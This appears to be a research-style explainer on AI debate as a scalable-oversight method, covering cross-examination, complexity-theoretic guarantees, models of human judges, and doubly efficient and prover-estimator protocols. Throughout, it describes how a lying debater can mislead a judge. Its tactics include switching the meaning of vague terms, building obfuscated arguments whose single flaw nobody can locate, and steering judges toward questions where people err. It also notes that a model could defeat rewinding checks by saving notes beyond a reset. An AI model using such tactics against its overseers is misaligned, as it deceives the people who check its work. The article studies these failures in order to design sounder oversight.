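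The honest debater could ask what "between" means, and in a case this small that would probably be enough. But the physics debates contained many vague terms, and the debaters had only 250 characters. One liar argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the trapped air no longer displaces any water, so the total stays the same. If the term includes the air, the displacement doesn't increase. The liar talked about the ice alone when defending the claim about displacement, and included the air when defending the claim about overflowing. The honest debater could not reliably explain this switch to the judge in so little space.

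Both arguments have the same form. The liar says that X is true and that X implies Y. On one reading X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on another it implies Y but is false. Judges can't just rule against anyone who is vague, because honest debaters are also vague when they have so little space.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to deal with this. A debater can pick an earlier statement by the opponent and write a question about it. A copy of the opponent, as it was just after making that statement, answers. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. The debater can repeat the question perhaps ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes almost none of the judge's time.

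In the team's worked example, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols <, > and =. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose a definition to suit the attack. It answers that the range covers numbers greater than 5 and up to 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim that it contains two is false, and the honest debater attacks that claim. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted both counts and objected that they don't add up to five different primes.

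If different copies give different definitions, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. If the copy refuses to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the refusal, and the liar will find it hard to rely on the claim later. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still work for a liar. They report that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, which is much weaker evidence than a measured success rate would be.

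Repeated questioning could also help a liar. An honest debater may phrase one answer in ten badly, and the opponent can pick that one to show the judge.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The same problem explains why cross-examination lets ideal debaters settle questions in NEXP rather than only those in PSPACE. The halving method for checking a long simulation works only if Alice can write down the state at each midpoint. If the state is too large for the judge to read, she has to describe it vaguely. Some readings of her description may follow from the starting state and others may lead to the final state she claims, but no reading does both. Bob then can't tell which half to attack, as with "between" but on a much larger scale.

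NEXP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long. For example, a short program might describe a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points by computing, for any two points, whether a line joins them. The question is whether every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

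Suppose Alice says yes. Nobody could write out the full colouring. In a plain debate, Bob could ask her for the colours of two neighbouring points, but she would hear both questions and could make the second answer fit the first. With cross-examination, Bob puts each question to a separate copy of Alice, and the copies can't communicate. Their only safe strategy is to answer from a single colouring that they can all work out, such as the first valid one in some agreed order.

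If no valid colouring exists, any colouring the copies use must give two joined points the same colour. Bob asks one copy about each of those points and shows the judge the answers. If the copies don't stick to one colouring, he asks several of them about the same point until two disagree. In effect, Alice has committed to 2¹⁰⁰ answers, but the judge needs to read only two. If a valid colouring exists, her copies can all use it, and Bob has no such pair of answers to show.

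The judge does very little work here, but Bob has to find the clash among 2¹⁰⁰ points and predict what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues justify this by assuming that each debater, as a copy of the other, knows everything the other knows. This assumption may be too strong, since two copies of one model could each spend their effort on their own side of the case. NEXP may not be the upper limit, though. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sorts several proposals by the problems they can solve in principle, but its proofs give only lower bounds.

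Brown-Cohen and colleagues use cross-examination for computations short enough for both debaters to carry out. Alice writes down every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step and the earlier entries it depends on.

### Copying models and copying people

Cross-examination is easy to arrange for language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can run several copies of a model or, more efficiently, query the same model after deleting the earlier debate messages from its input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a version in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate and asks it whether a proposition is true. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

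A copy with no memory of the debate can say whether it thinks a proposition is true, but it can't explain what it meant by "between", because it doesn't know it used the word. Barnes and colleagues therefore let the copy remember everything up to the statement in question and delete only what came afterwards.

People's memories can't be cut back like this, so the OpenAI team designed substitutes. In one, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can rewind the debate to the statement in question. The opponent then settles on a meaning, and the debate continues from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep rewinding forever.

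Another substitute uses teams of two. Suppose Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he meant by an earlier statement. She asks a question about it, which Bob and his partner answer separately. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to that statement before answering. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The guess should be easy if Bob has adjusted his answer to suit the later debate.

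Barnes and colleagues had not tested this method, and readers who commented on their post found several weaknesses. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should always issue a challenge. A challenge also lets Alice's partner read the whole debate, so a team could use one just to pass on information. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from issuing one.

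One reader proposed a simpler rule, in which Alice asks a yes-or-no question and wins if Bob and his partner answer differently. Nobody has to guess, and Alice's partner isn't needed. But Bob and his partner could agree to always say yes, though randomly reversing the wording of the question would prevent this. Alice could also ask something so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well disagree.

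Blind guessing and leaks to a partner are problems only for human teams. Unclear questions are a problem for models too, since an honest model may answer the same one differently each time. The judge would then have to decide which contradictions matter, and the debaters could argue about that too.

Cross-examination may also make training unstable. A liar wants its copies to give consistent answers that its opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they choose the same move. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, but teammates who choose at random will often fail to match, and they can't agree on a move in secret. The researchers think the cross-examination game has no equilibrium for the same reason. If so, the usual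 argument for debate, that training will settle into an equilibrium where honesty wins, would need to change.

Cross-examination also doesn't help when the liar doesn't know where the flaw in its own argument is. Its copies can then answer every question consistently, while the honest debater knows that something is wrong but can't find it. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's follow-up to the physics debates, describes this as the obfuscated argument problem. Prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol, avoids the problem but gives up counterarguments. How to restore counterarguments, and then cross-examination, without losing that advantage is still an open problem, according to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute.

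## What do the theorems assume about the judge?

In the 2018 theorem, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, never makes a mistake, and has code that both debaters can read. Human judges make mistakes, and debaters can't read their code. Later work replaces this program with judges that are more like people, but usually adds a condition or gives a weaker guarantee.

### How little a program has to read

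Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, also model the judge as a program and study how much of a debate it has to read. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. The transcript can be much longer than that.

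Suppose a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each, can compute the answer. If it has s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice, who argues for "no", writes down the value of every gate, which takes about a million bits.
2. Bob, who argues for "yes", names one gate. This takes 20 bits.
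3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, Alice's value for that gate, and the values of its two inputs, which makes 23 bits.
4. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if he has named the output gate and Alice's own value there is "yes". Otherwise Alice wins.

If the true answer is "yes", Alice must either write down a wrong value for some gate or admit that the output is "yes", and Bob can point to either. If the true answer is "no", she can write down the true values, and Bob has nothing to point to. Doubling the size of the circuit means the judge has to read one more bit.

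The same trick works on the judge's own program, so the judge can check one disputed step instead of reading the whole transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that reading O(log n) bits of the transcript (at most a constant times log n, for an input of n bits) is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an added hint of polynomial length, which can depend only on the input's length.

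The constant factor matters in practice. The paper's conclusion mentions around 20 queries for a million-bit input, whatever the computation. But 20 is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on every bit of the input, and the theorem guarantees only that some multiple of it is enough. If the judge's program takes n³ gates for an n-bit input, the bound is 63 bits, which is still very little to read. Letting the judge choose bits at random can't bring the minimum below log₂ n − 3.

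It would be hard to prove that debate needs much more than this, because a lower bound on debate would also be a lower bound on circuit size. For example, if some question in NP required log₂ n + 6 bits, its circuits would need at least 8n gates.

These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge reads every bit correctly. They also measure the judge's work in bits rather than human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how far questions about human values would increase that work.

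### A judge that can only be asked

A more realistic model treats the human judge as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. In their work on doubly efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a task as written instructions, some of which call for human judgment, such as "leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw". Each such instruction requires a query to the oracle. The debaters can query it too, which in practice means predicting what people would say. Only the judge's queries go to real people and use up their time.

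The 2018 theorem still holds with this judge. The judge's program runs once, at the end, on the statements the debaters made, so the debater on the true side still has a winning reply to every move even if the program stops to ask a person something.

Results about a single prover are more fragile. The best known is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. It shows that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, and can almost never convince it of a false one. If this worked with a human as the verifier, a second debater would be much less necessary.

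The proof turns logic into arithmetic. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier then tests the prover's claims at random numbers other than 0 and 1, where a false claim almost always gives the wrong value. To do this, the verifier has to evaluate its own program at a point such as x = 17, which it can do if it has the code. A person can say whether a contract is fair if a deadline is binding or if it isn't, but the question has no answer when "the deadline is binding" has the value 17.

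With some black boxes the theorem is false, so a cleverer proof wouldn't solve this. Chen and colleagues explain why, drawing on a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose the answer to a question depends on whether the number of "yes" answers among 1,000 human judgments is odd. A lone prover can reverse the result by misreporting one judgment. A judge who repeats ten of the 1,000 questions at random has a 1% chance of catching the false report. In a debate, Bob names the false report and the judge repeats only that question.

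Black-box judgment also limits debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that, for one broad class of problems, such judgment sets a minimum on the resources any protocol needs.

### One prover and a spot check

Chen and colleagues need only one prover because they exclude questions like the odd-or-even one. They require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. If errors in up to 1% of the answers can't change the output, a prover who claims a wrong output must give a list in which more than 1% of the answers are false. A judge who checks 300 of them at random has less than a 5% chance of missing all the false ones, however long the list is.

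The prover must fix its list before it learns which answers the judge will check. One of their protocols enforces this with cryptography. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) instead have the judge reset the model to the moment just after it computed the list, ask for one entry, and reset it again before asking for the next. This fails if the model can save notes somewhere the reset doesn't reach.

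Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with the judge from the 2018 digit experiment as the oracle. The largest computation contained 2²⁶ queries, or about 67 million. The verifier typically made about 76 and had roughly a one in a trillion chance of accepting a wrong output. So few random checks could achieve that only if about 30% of the answers were false whenever the output was wrong. The test computations must therefore have been extremely robust, and computations for real tasks may not be.

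Chen and colleagues also study the alternative condition that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. One query is then enough, but the judge must be able to query the oracle at points that don't correspond to any ordinary question. This may be workable when the oracle is a database, but the original difficulty returns when the oracle is a person.

Single-prover protocols don't need an honest debater, which helps if a developer trusts neither model. But they do need the task to be robust, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This should work against scattered mistakes, but not against one that most people share. The protocols also need a description of the computation in advance, so they don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do.

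### A judge whose answers vary

People disagree, and the same person may answer a question differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this as a noisy oracle and handle it with their protocol for random processes, in which Alice states probabilities and Bob may dispute them. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and says three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, researchers ask many raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

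Even if the Lipschitz constant K is 1, so that the final probability is off by at most the largest single error, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million ratings to settle one dispute. This number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but a practical version would have to use far fewer.

A noisy judge also differs from a mistaken one. If three quarters of people see a flaw that isn't there, Alice's correct answer is three quarters, and the protocol treats the study as flawed to that degree. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct.

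Zhang and colleagues instead model a person who checks a single AI's claim and sometimes gets a check wrong. The person accepts the claim only after it passes several checks. Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim more chances to be rejected by mistake. If the AI always responds adequately and the person performs each check correctly 95% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of passing ten checks. However, someone has to supply the error rates, and the experiments used language models in place of people.

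### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a judge who reasons well but can take in only a few facts. They call their model feature debate:

1. The world is a list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. Both debaters know all the values. The judge knows only how likely each possible world is.
2. The question asks for a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of the features. Both debaters answer at the same time.
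3. The debaters take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed N of them. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the judge could check it.
4. The judge works out the expected answer from the revealed features. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins, by an amount that depends on how much closer it is.

The honest debater wins if the answer depends on at most N features, because it can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does, and the judge then knows the answer.

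With more features, honesty can fail badly. Suppose a contract is valid exactly when all ten of its clauses are lawful, and all ten are. Each debater may reveal three features, and the judge initially thinks each clause is as likely to be lawful as not. The honest debater reveals three lawful clauses, while the opponent brings up irrelevant facts. Seven clauses remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the contract is valid at (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. Because the reward depends on the judge's estimate, both debaters do best by answering 0.8% from the start.

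Kovařík and Carey describe two other kinds of failure. If the answer depends on whether an odd number of features have the value 1, the judge's estimate can stay at 50%, or swing from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other with each new fact. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an apparent problem that takes the honest one several turns to explain away. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if speaking last is a big advantage, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. But this test would miss the contract example, where the speaking order makes no difference.

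These failures are partly due to the model's rules, which let debaters reveal only raw facts. If Alice could claim that all ten clauses are lawful, and Bob had to name one that isn't, the judge could settle the dispute by checking that one clause. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to be critical to debate's success. Their judge also ignores that the debaters chose the evidence, and so learns nothing when Bob fails to produce an unlawful clause.

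### A judge who is reliably wrong

The hardest judge is one with fixed false beliefs, such as the judge in the prime-counting game who thinks 15 is prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this case open in their work on doubly efficient debate. They asked whether debate could still work if the oracle were wrong about a limited set of questions, either an arbitrary set or one chosen at random.

In an online comment, Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a huge computation that people could in principle carry out in full. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may already give the wrong answer, and even a perfect shortcut would give the same one. He worries in particular about using AI to do safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause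 systematic errors.

A 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Before the debate, Bob marks up to a share ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many errors.

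In the prime-counting game, Bob could mark one of the sixteen numbers to change the judge's answer for it. If Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes, Bob marks 15 and corrects the judge's mistake. But he can also defeat the true claim that there are exactly six by marking any number. Alice can still win with a claim that leaves room for error, such as that fewer than ten of the numbers are prime. The rule therefore protects against false claims but also excludes true ones that are fragile, much as robustness does in the single-prover protocols.

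Bob can't write out a list covering every possible question. The post suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it, from the same saved state each time, whether it would mark the question at hand. Researchers could sample questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post gives no efficient way for it to do this.

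It is also unclear which set of questions ε should be measured over. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the judge towards strange questions, nearly all of them from that 1%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this, arguing that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that human input is reliable enough on the questions people will actually judge.

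Measuring ε on everyday questions would also give Bob too much power. One reader of the post noted that the questions that matter to any single debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. If Bob knows the topic when he chooses, he can mark every relevant question and defeat almost any true claim. In the version with a saved copy, the debate's question comes first, so he would probably know the topic. Measuring ε on the questions that trained debaters raise would prevent this, but people may be wrong about a much larger share of those.

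Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply suggested comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. It also suggested raising ε until debate stops being useful, then lowering it slightly. That second method would set ε by what keeps debate useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

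## Can an honest debater win with limited computation?

Even with a perfect judge, an honest debater can lose if it knows that its opponent's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through a very large number of steps. Only a few of the steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

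### Arguing that a composite number is prime

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits (2,048 bits) whose two prime factors nobody has publicly found. The size matters because smaller numbers of this kind are being factored. Weis (2026) published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*, having found them with the AI model Claude. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

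We can show that RSA-2048 isn't prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run the same test on RSA-2048 almost instantly.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she divides the range from 2 to the square root into 1,024 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from a primality test that one of these claims is false. But if every interval is equally likely to contain the factor, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of challenging the right claim. He must then narrow that interval down to a single number that the judge can try dividing by. If Bob always knew which half of the range contained the factor,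 he could find it by repeated halving in about a thousand rounds.

Bob can argue that the test is reliable and RSA-2048 fails it. His argument rests on a mathematical proof with several steps, so Alice can reply as he did to her, that one of the steps must be wrong although she can't tell which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains a mistake but can't locate it. Every step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be right, but so will almost every step in Alice's.

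Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would defeat debate. Bob could point out that the proof behind the test is fairly easy to check, whereas factoring is known to be hard, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence in his case than in hers. One reader of their post asked why the judge couldn't check all of Bob's steps, and here the judge probably could. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by arguments from their experiments with people, where the honest and dishonest cases looked alike.

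### Obfuscation in the physics debates

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Their recipe works like this:

1. Start with the false answer.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies the answer.
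4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way.

The recipe works exactly in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the liar picks a statement A that may or may not be true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. With suitable choices, each further split of a false statement gives one true and one false statement, while a true statement splits into two true ones. After ten rounds the liar has 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, and which one is false depends on facts that neither debater knows.

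In the team's worked examples, which included the iceberg and a ball on a string, the first few branches didn't show which half contained the mistake, and finding it seemed to require reading every claim. Honest arguments were also long, and two already had around 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too demanding.

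A debater who can't locate a mistake can only offer probabilities, and these are awkward to reward. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the liar says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever was closer, the liar wins 98% of the time. The team therefore proposed scoring debaters by how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the liar gains about 0.02 when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. The honest debater does better on average, but gains only in the one debate in fifty where the claim is false. If only one of 1,024 claims is false, an honest debater who attacks at random would wait about a thousand debates for the reward.

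The experiments are better evidence that people can construct these arguments than that the arguments win debates. The team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. It was also less clear that the arguments helped the liar in free-form debates, where evasion and ambiguity already worked well.

### How much a bounded debater can prove

Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that the best play in a debate may take more computation than any debater has. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation deliberately, in ordinary language. An obfuscated argument may take polynomial time to write but exponential time to refute, which would make lying easier than refuting the lie.

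Some debate researchers had hoped that a model with a compact understanding of a subject could defend it piece by piece, even if a full explanation in human terms would be exponentially long. They now think that debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on questions in a class called MA. For these questions, the whole argument must be short enough for a prover to write down in polynomial length and for a verifier to check in polynomial time using random choices.

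Arguments that a layperson can verify step by step leave out much of what experts know. An expert is often right to be 90% confident of something without being able to write such an argument for it. Somebody who has solved hundreds of physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, and this feeling can be reliable even though it isn't a chain of reasoning. Iterated amplification has much the same problem, as a reply under the post explains. A person may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and nobody can tell this from a good split without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

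Barnes and Christiano suggested that an argument can be trusted if it is small enough for a random search to find any mistake, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to overturn it. They also suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws.

### Procedures that both sides can carry out

Doubly efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets Alice support her answer only by following a step-by-step procedure that Bob can also carry out. It is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less, and ideally asks people a fixed number of questions, however long the procedure is.

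For RSA-2048, the procedure could be the test for primes, which takes about 2,000 squarings, each followed by taking a remainder. The number fails this test, so if Alice claims that it passes, at least one of the intermediate results she has to list must be wrong. Bob does the same calculation and names the first result that differs from his, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't bring up her 1,024 intervals, because searching them isn't part of the procedure.

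The caffeine review is a procedure that also needs human judgment. The written plan is to search for studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. We assume for now that everyone would answer any question of judgment the same way.

One protocol repeatedly halves the review. Alice states where the review stood at the midpoint, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. Bob knows which half to choose because he has done the review himself. His total work stays proportional to the length of the review, since each stretch he has to redo is half as long as the last. The judge has to read Alice's description of every midpoint, so the judge's time depends on how much the reviewer must remember from one step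 to the next. If the reviewer's notes fit on one page, a review of 1,024 steps gives the judge about ten pages to read. If later steps depend on the full text of every study, each description is as long as all the studies combined, and halving saves the judge little time.

In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out the whole review and Bob points to one wrong entry, so how much she had to remember no longer matters. Bob has the correct review, so he can always find a wrong entry in hers if the conclusion is wrong.

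The table gives the guarantees for these two protocols and a third that allows people to disagree. T is the number of steps in the procedure, S is the memory it needs, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. The entries omit constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments | Honest side wins |
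|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | Constant | Always |
| Full transcript, one error named | T log T | l log T | Constant | Always |
| Stated probabilities | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | At least 3 times in 5 |

### When people disagree about a step

People won't all agree on whether a study is flawed. The protocol with stated probabilities, which also handles random processes, allows for this disagreement. For each such question, Alice states what share of people would find a flaw, and the debaters settle the question by jointly flipping a coin weighted by that share. Bob can abort the debate to dispute her figure, but he loses if the raters' answers support it.

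If Bob never aborts, the outcome of the last step decides the debate, so the honest side can lose through bad luck. The protocol applies to questions where the procedure gives "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3 when that is the right answer, and below 1/3 when it isn't. In both cases the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5. Irving (2023) writes in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* that this probability only has to exceed 1/2. Repeating the debate then makes the verdict more reliable. At 3/5 per debate, the majority verdict of 101 debates is right about 98% of the time.

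The guarantee also needs the Lipschitz condition, which has an exact form. Let O stand for people's actual judgments and O′ for any other set of judgments. Write P[M^O(x) = 1] for the probability that procedure M answers "yes" to question x when it relies on O. The procedure is K-Lipschitz if, for every x,

|P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K × max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

where z ranges over the questions that people might have to judge.

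Three simple procedures give an idea of the size of K:

- Pick one of 1,000 studies at random and report whether a rater finds it flawed. The final probability is an average over the studies, so K is about 1.
- Ask 1,001 raters who are evenly divided and report the majority view. If each rater's chance of saying "yes" rises from 50% to 51%, the chance of a "yes" majority rises from 50% to about 74%. K is about 25.
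- Approve a contract only if raters find all of its 1,000 clauses sound. If the chance of approval for each clause falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance for the contract falls from 100% to 37%. K is at least 632.

For a procedure of 1,000 steps, the protocol saves work only if K is well below 32, the square root of 1,000. Even the majority vote is too close to that limit to save much. The contract is far beyond it, even though Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with long legal documents in which a misplaced comma has cost millions. The full-transcript protocol can handle such a document, but only if raters always agree. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise a constant number of human judgments for any procedure that involves chance and don't mention K. The number is constant only when K doesn't grow with the length of the procedure.

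The paper gives no value of K for the caffeine review. K should be small if removing any few studies would not change the conclusion, and large if many borderline decisions push the result the same way.

### Where 20 million ratings come from

The figure of 20 million ratings per dispute, for K = 1, follows from the protocol's constants. The protocol sets a precision parameter d to 150 × K, so that small misstatements by Alice can't move the final probability by more than 1/150. The judge rules against her if her figure differs from the raters' by 1/(4d) or more, which is 1/600. If she says that 75% of people would find a flaw in a study, the raters' share must fall between about 74.8% and 75.2%. The formula for the number of ratings is

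192 × d² × ln 100 = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

With K = 10 it would be about 2 billion.

These constants are larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, would give the same reliability with a sixth of the ratings. Setting d to 10 in the same proof reduces the original figure to about 88,000, though the honest side then wins only about 54% of the time as Alice and 51% as Bob. Even 88,000 ratings of one study would be too expensive to collect, but the theorem is about scaling rather than practical cost.

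The debaters also need a lot of computation. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability by sampling its own predictions of what people would say. For a thousand-step procedure with K = 1, this takes about 50 million predictions per step, or 50 billion in all. A model could state the probability directly, but the proof requires Alice's estimate to be within 1/1,200 of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that they may be overestimating how well models can predict human judgment, and they leave open whether less accurate predictions would be enough.

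*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked proof, written in Lean, of the central theorem that the protocol with stated probabilities is correct. The proof counts only the questions put to people or predicted by the debaters, not the rest of the computation. Its constants differ from the paper's, and the paper tells readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. Its random numbers come from outside the debate, so it doesn't cover the joint coin flip between Alice and Bob. Irving called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

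### An argument that a person could check in full

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow Alice, instead of the researcher, to come up with the plan for the caffeine review. The researcher asks only whether caffeine improves learning, and Alice writes a plan, justifies each part of it, and carries it out. The procedure then has two parts, checking that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and executing the plan. Bob can dispute a step in either part, and the same guarantees hold. The time limit on the honest debater doesn't include the time needed to find a good plan, because the theorem assumes Alice already has one.

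In return, Alice has to write out an argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. It may be far too long for anyone to read in practice, but its length must be polynomial and a person must be able to judge each step. Barnes and Christiano had reached essentially the same limit with MA. Doubly efficient debate stays within this limit, but people only have to settle one disputed step instead of checking the whole argument.

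A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post had suggested something similar, with both debaters writing out their full arguments and then quoting from each other's. Barnes and Christiano replied that this is close to how debate would probably run in practice. They added that once the arguments are short enough to write out, developers could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate human judgment check every step. In doubly efficient debate, Bob does that checking, but he is rewarded for finding mistakes, and real people decide whether he has found one.

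Neither arrangement helps when Alice is right for reasons she can't write down. She may have learned from thousands of studies to recognise the ones that won't replicate, without having an argument a rater could follow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect very capable systems to run polynomial-time computations that have no short transcript people could verify. They ask whether some protocol could handle such cases while still giving the honest side an efficient strategy. Their next proposal, prover-estimator debate, lets the honest side win without locating the flaw.

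## Can the honest side win without finding the flaw?

In prover-estimator debate, a debater who can't locate a flaw gives odds on where it might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the protocol in June 2025 and a corrected version in July 2026. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where, and the programmer probably can't either. A reviewer who has to name the faulty line will usually lose, but one allowed to give odds may be able to say honestly that each part has about a 5% chance of being wrong.

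### How the game runs

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule known to everyone turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, for example "true if most of the subclaims are true".
3. Bob states how probable each subclaim is. Strictly, he gives a probability to every combination of answers, because subclaims may stand or fall together.
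4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In the prime-counting game, Bob chose which half to dispute, so he had to know where the error was. Here Alice chooses both how to split a claim and which part to debate next.

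Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and until the last round their rewards depend on whether Bob contradicts himself. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 30%. He then gives a probability for each subclaim, and a random draw that neither debater controls uses these probabilities to pick the subclaims' answers. The rule turns those answers into a verdict on the claim. If the verdict comes out "true" 80% of the time, his estimates disagree by 50 percentage points. Alice gains half a point on average if she said that 30% was too low, and loses half a point if she said it was too high. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the draw.

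Later rounds count for more. In a debate with three splits, the weights might be 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and then 1 for the round that a person judges. Alice also receives a small opening reward, equal to 1/256 times the probability that Bob gave to her answer to the main claim.

### One false subclaim among a hundred

The simplest obfuscated argument has q subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Let q be 100, and suppose a person can judge any single subclaim.

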